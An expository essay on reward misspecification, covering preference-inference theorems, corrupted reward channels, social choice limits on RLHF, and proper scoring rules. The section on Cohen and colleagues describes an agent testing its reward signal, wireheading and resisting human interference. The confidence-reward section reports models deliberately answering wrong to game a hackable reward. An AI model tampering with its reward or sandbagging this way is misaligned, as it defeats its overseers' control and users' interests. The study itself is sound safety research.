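The same reasoning applies to language models trained on people's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons leave the rewards for each prompt uncertain by a constant, since adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no comparison. This is harmless because the model doesn't choose its prompts, so the constants change every policy's average reward by the same amount. The bigger dangers are responses that nobody compared and people who don't judge as the learner assumes. In Marklund and colleagues' 2025 result, for example, people also consider where each stretch of behaviour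 leads.

### Opposite rewards behind the same behaviour

A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a theorem about this ambiguity. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the resulting policy has to infer both R and p.

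Without assumptions about the planner, an observer can't infer anything about a person's reward from their policy. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help.

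When too many explanations fit the data, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any planner p has a counterpart, −p, that flips the sign of whatever reward it receives and then plans as p does. Given −R, −p therefore behaves exactly like p given R. A program for (−p, −R) needs only two more minus signs than one for (p, R), so simplicity can hardly distinguish a person who rationally pursues R from one who anti-rationally pursues its opposite.

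A similar argument shows that some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Every pair that fits must produce the observed policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. And anyone with a program for the policy can turn it into an absurd pair by adding a few lines. What such a pair would mean for the person depends on the reward in it:

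| Planner | Inferred reward | What an AI that maximises the reward does |
|---|---|---|
| The person's real one | R | What the person wants |
| The real one with its sign flipped | −R | The worst it can by the person's standards |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything, since all policies tie |
| Takes the best immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person would do | Imitates the person |

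The last explanation is wrong about human psychology, but an AI that acted on it would do no worse than the person. Acting on the second explanation could lead to severe harm.

How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language, and a perverse language could give the sensible explanation the shortest program. The proofs therefore assume a language in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, because a sensible account of human biases has to contain a lot of detail. They support this with evidence such as disagreements between cultures about what is rational.

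They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about people's rewards or rationality, that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, although the theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and a designer could try to build those assumptions into a machine. The standard assumption, that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, rules out the explanation with the flipped sign. But it fails when people err systematically, because a learner that sees a chess player fall for the same trap every week concludes that the player likes the trap.

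Asking people what they want still requires an assumption, since answers are behaviour too, and an anti-rational person would give anti-rational answers. But the assumption might be as weak as "people usually try to answer truthfully", which is hardly controversial, even if no amount of observation could prove it to a complete sceptic.

### When the reward signal is false

So far the data have been accurate but incomplete. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that may receive false rewards. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there.

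They first allow every possible corruption. By Theorem 11, any agent then loses, in the worst case, at least half as much as the worst possible agent. To see why, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. These observations could be accurate, or the sensor could be reversing every reward, so that the cakes are worth 1 and the shower 0. A robot that spends a share x of its time in the shower loses 1 − x per step in the first case and x in the second, so it loses at least one half in one of them. The general proof pairs every world with a reversed one that produces the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann use this theorem to quantify the harm from inferring the wrong reward, treating human behaviour as the corrupted signal.

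Everitt and colleagues say that the theorem is not surprising, since allowing every corruption removes any connection between the signal and the truth. They therefore consider a much easier problem, in which only a few states may be corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, they prove in Theorem 16 that an ordinary reward-maximiser can do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that treats the signal as evidence and tries to infer the true reward. With 100 states, two of them corrupt, either agent can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 in reward per step. This is because the agent settles on a favourite state once it has seen the observed reward in every state. In another world with the same observations, that state is the worst, and a state with a low observed reward is the best.

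The agent fails because it learns about a state only by being in it, so it has nothing to check the sensor in the shower against. It can avoid this with what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which lets it also learn about a state from other states. A supervisor back in the laboratory might tell the robot what standing in showers is worth, or the robot might learn it from stories about people. Suppose that feedback is corrupted in at most q states. If the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, it can work out the entire true reward, because a majority of more than 2q reports must be correct (Theorem 19). The average loss per step of an agent that does this tends to zero (Theorem 20).

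This guarantee requires the agent to explore everything, so the environment must contain no irreversible mistakes. In the proof, the agent explores by random walk. For 100 states, four actions and at most ten expected steps between any two states, the bound on the walk's length is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps, though a better plan could be far quicker. The majority vote also works only if the errors depend on where the agent is, as sensor faults do. If every supervisor has the same false belief about showers, more reports only repeat the mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

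The agent may also influence the feedback it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a password but has an incentive to reveal the password, because it is rewarded for correct entries. The paper defines "uninfluenceable" learning processes, which an agent cannot manipulate at all. In such a process, learning a reward is like updating beliefs about a fact that the agent's actions don't change.

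### Is the outcome good, or only the signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even if the sensor has never failed, an agent could not tell what its reward is about. For example, a robot might have earned a reward of 1 whenever a camera showed clean dishes. Its experience would fit the hypothesis that clean dishes are what counts just as well as the hypothesis that what counts is the number 1 arriving in its memory.

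The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a photograph of clean dishes in front of the camera. If a 1 arrives while the sink is full, the result is evidence against the first hypothesis and matches the prediction of the second. No result could count against the second, because any reward the agent records has, by definition, arrived. An agent that comes to believe the second hypothesis has a reason to take control of the signal, which researchers call wireheading, and to prevent people from interfering.

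The paper's conclusion is about severe harm, and it depends on six assumptions. Cohen restates and defends them in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal is what counts.
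4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four, the agent tests the signal and then has an incentive to control it. The last two are about whether it could get that control despite human opposition.

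It is close to a logical point that past data fit both hypotheses, but the assumptions are judgements about future systems. In an estimate meant to err on the side of optimism, Cohen gives a 40 per cent chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40 per cent of extremely advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the problem. Cohen puts the chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption at 10 per cent.

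The best-known objection, "reward is not the optimisation target", is that training by reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. A program rewarded for winning at chess might simply try to win at chess. Cohen agrees that this could happen in chess but not in general, because an agent with 50 attempts to master an unfamiliar video game must work out where its score comes from and then pursue that. The objectors reply that people master new games by starting with a sense of what success looks like and refining it. Cohen answers that refining an idea of success according to the score is the same as deliberately optimising the score, and that an agent that finds this strategy effective in new games will find it effective elsewhere.

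The video game example shows that some tasks require an agent to model the source of its reward. It doesn't show whether an agent trained on games with a displayed score would also do this in work such as washing dishes. That depends on how training generalises.

Designers can also try to break particular assumptions. For an agent that only ever sees chessboards, "the world is a chessboard" may be a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer and its memory, in which case the third assumption fails, as Cohen concedes. An agent that cares only about the near future loses a larger share of what it cares about by experimenting, and one that has stopped learning has no use for experiments. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room for the length of a task could undermine the fifth assumption.

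*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers design principles that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process. Cohen objects that the paper's remedy for tampering with the inputs to a reward function requires an agent that already knows how its environment works, and that nobody can give an agent this knowledge of the real world.

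Cohen also doubts that richer feedback would help, and the apparent conflict with the theorems on decoupled feedback comes from different assumptions. In those theorems, the agent is given two facts: its feedback concerns the true rewards of states, and only a limited number of places corrupt that feedback. Cohen's agent is given neither, so it cannot rule out that a supervisor's report from the laboratory might itself be the objective. The designer has to supply these assumptions because the data cannot, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners.

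These results show that a learner may have no evidence for choosing between rewards, but none of them proves that a given proxy can be exploited. How much this matters depends on which reward the learner ends up with. It could be a shaped copy of the true reward, which can't be gamed, or the exact negative of the true reward, in which case any increase in the learned reward lowers the true one.

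## Do Arrow's theorem and other aggregation results show that objectives can be gamed?

So far, the true objective has been one designer's ranking. But most AI systems serve many people who disagree, so a developer has to combine their rankings before optimising anything. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such combinations, has two famous impossibility theorems. Arrow's theorem concerns whether a satisfactory combined ranking exists, and it involves no optimiser. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns gaming by the people who report their preferences, rather than by a system optimising the combined ranking.

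### A cycle among three voters

Suppose three housemates share a cleaning robot and disagree about which room it should clean.

| Housemate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen |
| Ben | Bedroom | Kitchen | Attic |
| Cleo | Kitchen | Attic | Bedroom |

Ana and Cleo prefer the attic to the bedroom, Ana and Ben prefer the bedroom to the kitchen, and Ben and Cleo prefer the kitchen to the attic. These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. A reward function gives each room a number, and numbers can't be ranked in a loop, so any reward function that doesn't score all three rooms equally reverses at least one of the three majorities.

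The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule avoids this kind of trouble entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking might have to meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule can handle any coherent individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
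- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, with at least two. Majority voting fails because it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot, always produces a ranking but violates independence.

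Arrow's theorem doesn't establish the claim at any of the five strengths. Even a misranking requires a true objective that the proxy orders incorrectly, and the housemates' majority preferences don't form a ranking. If the housemates choose a ranking another way, such as by letting Ana decide this month, that ranking can serve as the true objective. Two housemates may still resent it, but a robot that optimises exactly that ranking cannot game it.

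### Voters who misreport

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a rule can be strategyproof only if one voter always decides the outcome. This holds for every rule that picks one winner without using chance, accepts every possible ranking and can elect at least three different options.

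The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose the robot can also stay in its dock, and two housemates rank the options attic, bedroom, kitchen, dock. The third has the same ranking but puts the bedroom above the attic. If each ranking gives its options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order, the attic beats the bedroom by 8 points to 7. If the third housemate falsely ranks the attic last, the attic drops to 6 points and the bedroom wins.

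A robot that then cleans the bedroom has optimised its objective faithfully, because the error was in the ballots. If the true objective is the honest Borda score, the lie makes the result fall one point short. The theorem does not guarantee such a shortfall. It shows that someone can gain by lying in some situation, but that gain may outweigh the other voters' loss, and the proof does not show that real voters will find the opportunity.

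### Ethical judgements that form a cycle

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives only rankings, so it doesn't apply if the rule can also use how strongly people feel. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) uses impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. These theorems still apply even if we know everyone's wellbeing as an exact number.

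Derek Parfit gave the best-known example. World A contains 100 people with a wellbeing of 10. World A+ contains the same 100 people, no worse off, and another 100 with a wellbeing of 2, whose lives are worth living. World B contains 200 people with a wellbeing of 7. Many people judge that A+ is no worse than A, since nobody has lost anything, and that B is better than A+, since it is more equal and has a higher total. But they also judge that B is worse than A. These three judgements form a cycle, so no complete ranking satisfies them all.

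Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Eckersley instead proposes an uncertain objective, which could be a partial order that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a probability distribution over complete rankings. The impossibility theorems then become lower bounds on uncertainty. If n judgements form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violation sum to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. Parfit's example has three judgements, so this bound is one third. At least two of the three must also be uncertain, because if two were certain, the third would certainly be violated.

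The drawback is that the objective no longer determines every choice. A partial order doesn't tell the system how to choose between the pairs it leaves unranked, and adding a fixed tie-breaking rule would turn it back into a complete ranking. A system that draws a ranking at random can treat identical cases differently. Averaging the rankings into a single score would restore consistency, but would again produce an ordinary objective that violates one of the judgements.

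If the ethical judgements count as the target, these theorems show that every complete ranking contains a misranking, but they don't show that optimising such a ranking does any damage. Eckersley proposes two conjectures that connect uncertainty in objectives with severe unintended consequences, but leaves both open. A proof of such a connection could show severe harm.

### What it costs to escape the theorems

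Suppose the housemates vote on how many hours a week the robot should run. Their preferences are single-peaked if each has an ideal number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. If their ideals are 2, 5 and 9 hours, the median is 5. The person who wants 9 can't raise the median by reporting 14, or any other number above 5, and reporting 3 would only lower it to 3. The mean is easy to manipulate, because the same person can raise it from 5.3 to 7 by reporting 14, or to exactly 9 by reporting 20.

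Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings behind a Condorcet cycle cannot be single-peaked. Whichever room we put in the middle of a line, one of the three housemates ranks it last. The restriction is strong, since many choices don't lie along a line. The median also isn't affected by how strongly people feel. Even if the third person has a dust allergy and the others hardly care, the robot still runs for 5 hours.

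A rule that adds up people's utilities does respond to how strongly they prefer an option. It satisfies weak Pareto, and its comparison of two options depends only on the utilities of those two. But it requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Option a is worth 0.5 to each, while option b is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. Honest reports select a, with a total of 1. If the first person claims that a is worth 0, the totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins. The first person gains 0.25, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

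Payments can remove the incentive to lie. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. The liar in the example would pay 0.5, the amount the second person loses, for a gain of 0.25. But the mechanism assumes that people value money alike, and somebody outside the group must keep the payments, since returning them could bring back the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says financial incentives are often impractical, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers VCG-style methods for fine-tuning a model on several people's reward models. Payments can also encourage honest forecasts, but forecasts can be checked against the eventual outcome, and reported preferences have no such check.

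Random dictatorship picks one person at random and chooses the option that person reports as their favourite. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked. However, the rule never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. Random dictatorship gives an average of 0.1 per person, while the compromise would give 0.9.

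### Preference training as an election

Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of pairs of responses. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when raters disagree, this procedure is equivalent to a Borda count. If data are unlimited and each response can receive any reward, the best fit makes each response's predicted win rate equal its actual one. A response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the rewards rank responses by how often they win.

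RLHF is therefore sensitive to irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count is. Suppose three raters prefer response x to y and two prefer y to x, so x wins by 3 points to 2. Adding a paraphrase of y that everyone ranks just below the original makes y win by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Whoever chooses which responses are compared can change the learned reward in this way even if every rater reports their preferences truthfully. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer must first decide what counts as similar.

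Real reward models can't give every response its own reward, because they must generalise to new responses. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that any fitting method in a broad class, including the usual one, can produce a reward that ranks y above x even when every rater prefers x. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may rank a pair wrongly even when everyone agrees on it.

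This is a misranking under any true objective that respects unanimity, but the fitting method causes it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, whose constraints include the unanimous comparisons. Any solution gives a reward that respects those comparisons, but a solution may not exist.

### Welfare lost with honest raters

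Comparisons reveal which response people prefer but say little about how much they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can matter. Each user values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the user's utility and β measures how reliably people pick what they like. At β = 5, someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, while someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so only 62 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case.

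Suppose a fifth of users value response x at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value x at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every response wins about half its comparisons. No method can tell x from hundreds of others, even with unlimited data. But x has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, so picking one of the others instead of x lowers average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

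Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. One method achieves this bound. Nash learning from human feedback does without a reward model and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. In the housemates' cycle, it would clean each room with probability one third.

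| Method | Distortion at β = 5, with no limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF | More than 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Distortion is generally a shortfall, but in the exponential case it can do net harm. Suppose there are three responses, one excellent, one passable and one niche, and β = 10. Two users in every 10,000 value the niche response at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everyone else values the excellent response at 1, the passable one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0. The niche response then beats the excellent one 2.5 times in 10,000, while the passable response beats the excellent one 2.2 times in 10,000. If almost every comparison involves the excellent response, RLHF therefore gives the niche response a higher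 reward than the passable one.

Now suppose the reference policy never gives the excellent response and chooses equally between the other two. A KL limit of 0.69 nats rules out the excellent response but allows RLHF to switch entirely to the niche one. Average utility falls from 0.05 to 0.0002. Nash learning avoids this because it compares the two available responses directly, and the passable one wins 73 per cent of the time.

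These bounds depend on how few comparisons the developer collects from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, which would let the developer optimise any measure of welfare. Even Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that this guarantee does not extend to subgroups, and studies how a model given some information about its users could protect several groups at once.

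### Raters who try to steer the model

Raters may also lie, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the implicit Borda count can give them a reason to. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing algorithm that adds up the raters' estimated rewards.

In a version of their example, ten raters want accurate answers, and an eleventh wants answers that mention a product but values the mention at only 0.01. The answers that mention it are inaccurate and happen to be formal, a quality nobody cares about. The eleventh rater gets them chosen by pretending to care intensely about formality, and the total true reward falls from about 1 to 0.01. This shortfall is large, and it is a net harm if the reference policy already gave mostly accurate answers.

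Making the algorithm strategyproof can also lower the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof algorithm achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof treats each action as a candidate in an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A deterministic strategyproof algorithm must either follow one rater's preferences or choose between only two actions, and both kinds can miss an action that nearly every rater likes. They also prove the bound for algorithms that use chance. If rewards can't be negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k, so no strategyproof algorithm has a better guarantee.

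They avoid the limit by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its responses independently. Each feature then becomes a separate vote between more and less, with no trade-offs between features. Their algorithm estimates every rater's weights, takes the median for each feature and allows for estimation error. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss in average reward is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), which approaches zero if there are many raters and far more comparisons from each.

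The second guarantee relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many raters, which is true if their weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 40 per cent of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −0.1. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so the algorithm minimises a feature that it should maximise, however many raters there are. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the average reward is −0.34 instead of 0.34, which is worse than leaving the feature at 0.

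Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, proving that it becomes strategyproof if raters answer without random errors and the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Unlike the system in the model above, theirs chooses responses at random, with the same average effect as picking a rater for each question and following that rater's choice, rather than always choosing the response with the highest learned reward. A rater can only raise the odds of a preferred response, so exaggerating achieves nothing. A model that fully maximises the learned reward lacks this protection.

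The worst case is bad here too. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to choosing at random. By that measure, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best result when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. This pattern did not arise in their four sets of real preferences, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The strategyproof method lost only a limited share of welfare on those sets.

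Among 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, some did worse than under random choice whether the system used RLHF, random dictatorship or the rule that maximises total welfare, which the averages don't show. A developer can guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, but raising that minimum lowers the average. These calculations assume that people reported their preferences honestly, so they don't measure how often real raters lie.

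## Which objectives provably resist gaming?

A proxy can differ from the true objective and still be safe to optimise. On a finite set of policies, a proxy can avoid misranking any of them, and a shaped copy of the true reward ranks every policy correctly. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody gains by lying to a rule that takes the median. Other guarantees hold however strong the optimiser is, and cover proxies that are nearly right about every policy, scoring rules that make honest forecasts optimal, and tests that no wrong answer can pass.

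### Proxies that are accurate for every policy

Suppose a proxy puts every policy's return within ε of its true value. Let J be the true return, Ĵ the proxy return, π* the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the proxy's accuracy, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, the same limit as for planning with a slightly wrong world model.

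The loss can be as large as 2ε. If two routines are truly worth 30 and 28 but both score 29, the proxy is off by 1 on each (ε = 1), and the optimiser may choose the worse one and lose 2.

The same argument works with the reference policy in place of π*. Optimising the proxy can lower the true return by at most 2ε from its starting value, and if the proxy return rises by more than 2ε, the true return must rise too. The proxy can still misrank policies, but when ε is small, these errors can do only slight harm.

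Designers are more likely to know a reward's error per step than its error over a whole return. With a discount factor γ, step errors of at most δ add up to a return error of at most ε = δ/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 per step gives ε = 1 when γ is 0.9 and ε = 10 when γ is 0.99, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate reward.

The difficulty is establishing that the proxy is accurate for *every* policy, including those that nobody has tried.

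### Accuracy on average is not enough

Developers usually test a learned reward by its average error on a set of examples. The household robot's proxy D is wrong only about hosing down the house, which it overrates by 104 a day. If one example in a million shows this, the average error is about 0.0001, but a robot that maximises D still floods the house.

If an action makes up a share q of the examples and the average error is δ, the error for that action is at most δ/q, because the average includes q times that error. The implications of this bound depend on whether the data or the error is fixed first.

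If the data are fixed in advance and include every action, a low enough average error guarantees a good result. When the five routines are equally common, an average error of 0.01 limits the error on each routine to 0.05 a day, or 0.5 in return, so the robot loses at most 1. If the rarest routine makes up one example in a million, the same guarantee requires an average error of at most 0.00000005.

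If the average error is fixed first, however small, some sets of data still allow a disaster. For example, proxy D stays within an average error of 0.01 whenever the hose appears in fewer than about one example in 10,400. A low test error is therefore no guarantee against disaster unless the developer also knows how well the data cover everything the optimiser could do.

For a language model, nearly all possible responses are missing from the data, so q is zero and the limit disappears. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) warns that preferences about responses the data cover poorly can be badly wrong and mislead the trained model. It also proves a limit on the loss for its own algorithm, which holds as long as the data cover good responses, even if they hardly cover bad ones.

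Such a guarantee is possible because overrating a policy is more dangerous than underrating it. Suppose a cautious proxy L never overrates any policy and underrates π* by at most w. If π̂ now maximises L, then

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ J(π*) − w

so the proxy needs to be accurate about only one good policy. A robot that assumed the worst about any routine missing from its data would never pick up the hose. It would also never discover an excellent routine that its data left out.

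Developers can also look for the errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does this for learned simulators by setting up a second reinforcement learning problem that rewards an agent for reaching situations where the simulator mispredicts the next step. The best possible return in that problem is an upper limit on how far the simulator can misestimate any policy's return. A real agent may not achieve that return, so the simulator may still have errors even if the agent finds none.

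### Rewards for honest probabilities

A forecaster's true objective might be to report an honest probability, which the designer has no way to look up. Suppose the forecaster reports a chance c of rain. A squared-error rule charges (1 − c)² if it rains and c² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes that the chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when c = p and positive otherwise. Reporting honestly is therefore the only optimal policy, and the designer only has to observe the weather. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

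Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1 rather than c = 0.7.

| Report when the chance is 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that one recent reward for language models doesn't necessarily reward honest confidence, because it uses the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

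### When the model also chooses the answer

A language model that states its confidence in its own answer has some control over what it is forecasting, which is whether that answer is right. When the reward depends only on squared error, an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right scores −0.21 on average, which is worse than the 0 scored by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on this reward, its accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent or less on every dataset.

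They work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair "non-hackable" if it has three properties: greater confidence raises f and lowers g, honest confidence is optimal, and an honest model earns more when its answer is likelier to be right. In the weak version, which allows ties, a smooth pair qualifies exactly when some function h, never positive, satisfies

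f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c)

and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0.

The proof starts from the expected reward, which is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c) if the answer has a chance p of being right. For honesty to be optimal, its slope must be zero at c = p, which gives the equation. Conversely, if the equation holds, the slope is h(c) × (c − p). Since h is never positive, the expected reward never falls as c rises towards p and never rises as c rises past p.

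An honest model's expected reward is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). As p increases, this changes at a rate of f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel. Giving a worse answer therefore never increases the expected reward if a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every level of confidence. The gap between the two rewards is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check the condition there.

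For example, a designer could give a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtract k times the squared error of the model's stated confidence. At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. With k = 1, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p² on average. With k = 2, it earns 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to answer its hardest questions wrong on purpose and report a confidence of 0.

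Tan and colleagues also give the result a betting interpretation, based on a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of c is like taking many such quizzes at once and answering only those with thresholds below c. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the totals are 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the k = 1 reward. Every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted set of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

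The table gives the trained model's accuracy on a reading task from which Tan and colleagues had randomly removed some of the source texts.

| Reward | Non-hackable? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, whatever the confidence | Weakly | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error, k = 1 | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error, k = 2 | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
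| Logarithmic penalty, plus 1 for a right answer | No | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On one set of mathematics problems, training with the two hackable rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. On another set, the k = 2 model did about as well as the model trained only for correctness, even on hard problems that it solved less than a third of the time. Hacking would have earned a higher reward on those problems, but the model didn't learn to do it during training.

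The theorem identifies the best policy under a reward, but training may not find that policy. Training with one strictly non-hackable reward still cut accuracy on the easier problems in the first mathematics set from 53 to 33 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the grader always marks right answers as correct.

### When a forecast changes the event

Most forecasters don't choose an answer, but people may act on their forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of its collapse, and a forecast of c makes the chance of collapse 0.2 + 0.7c. Only a forecast of two thirds is accurate, because it makes the chance of collapse two thirds. Its expected squared error is 0.22, slightly higher than the 0.20 for a forecast of 0. A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected error, 0.10, because it raises the chance of collapse to 0.9.

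The forecaster therefore reports that the bank is certain to fail, which makes its failure almost certain. The expected penalty still contains the term p(1 − p), but the forecaster can shrink it here by making the event more predictable, whereas no report could change it in the case of rain. This does net harm, which may be severe for the bank's customers.

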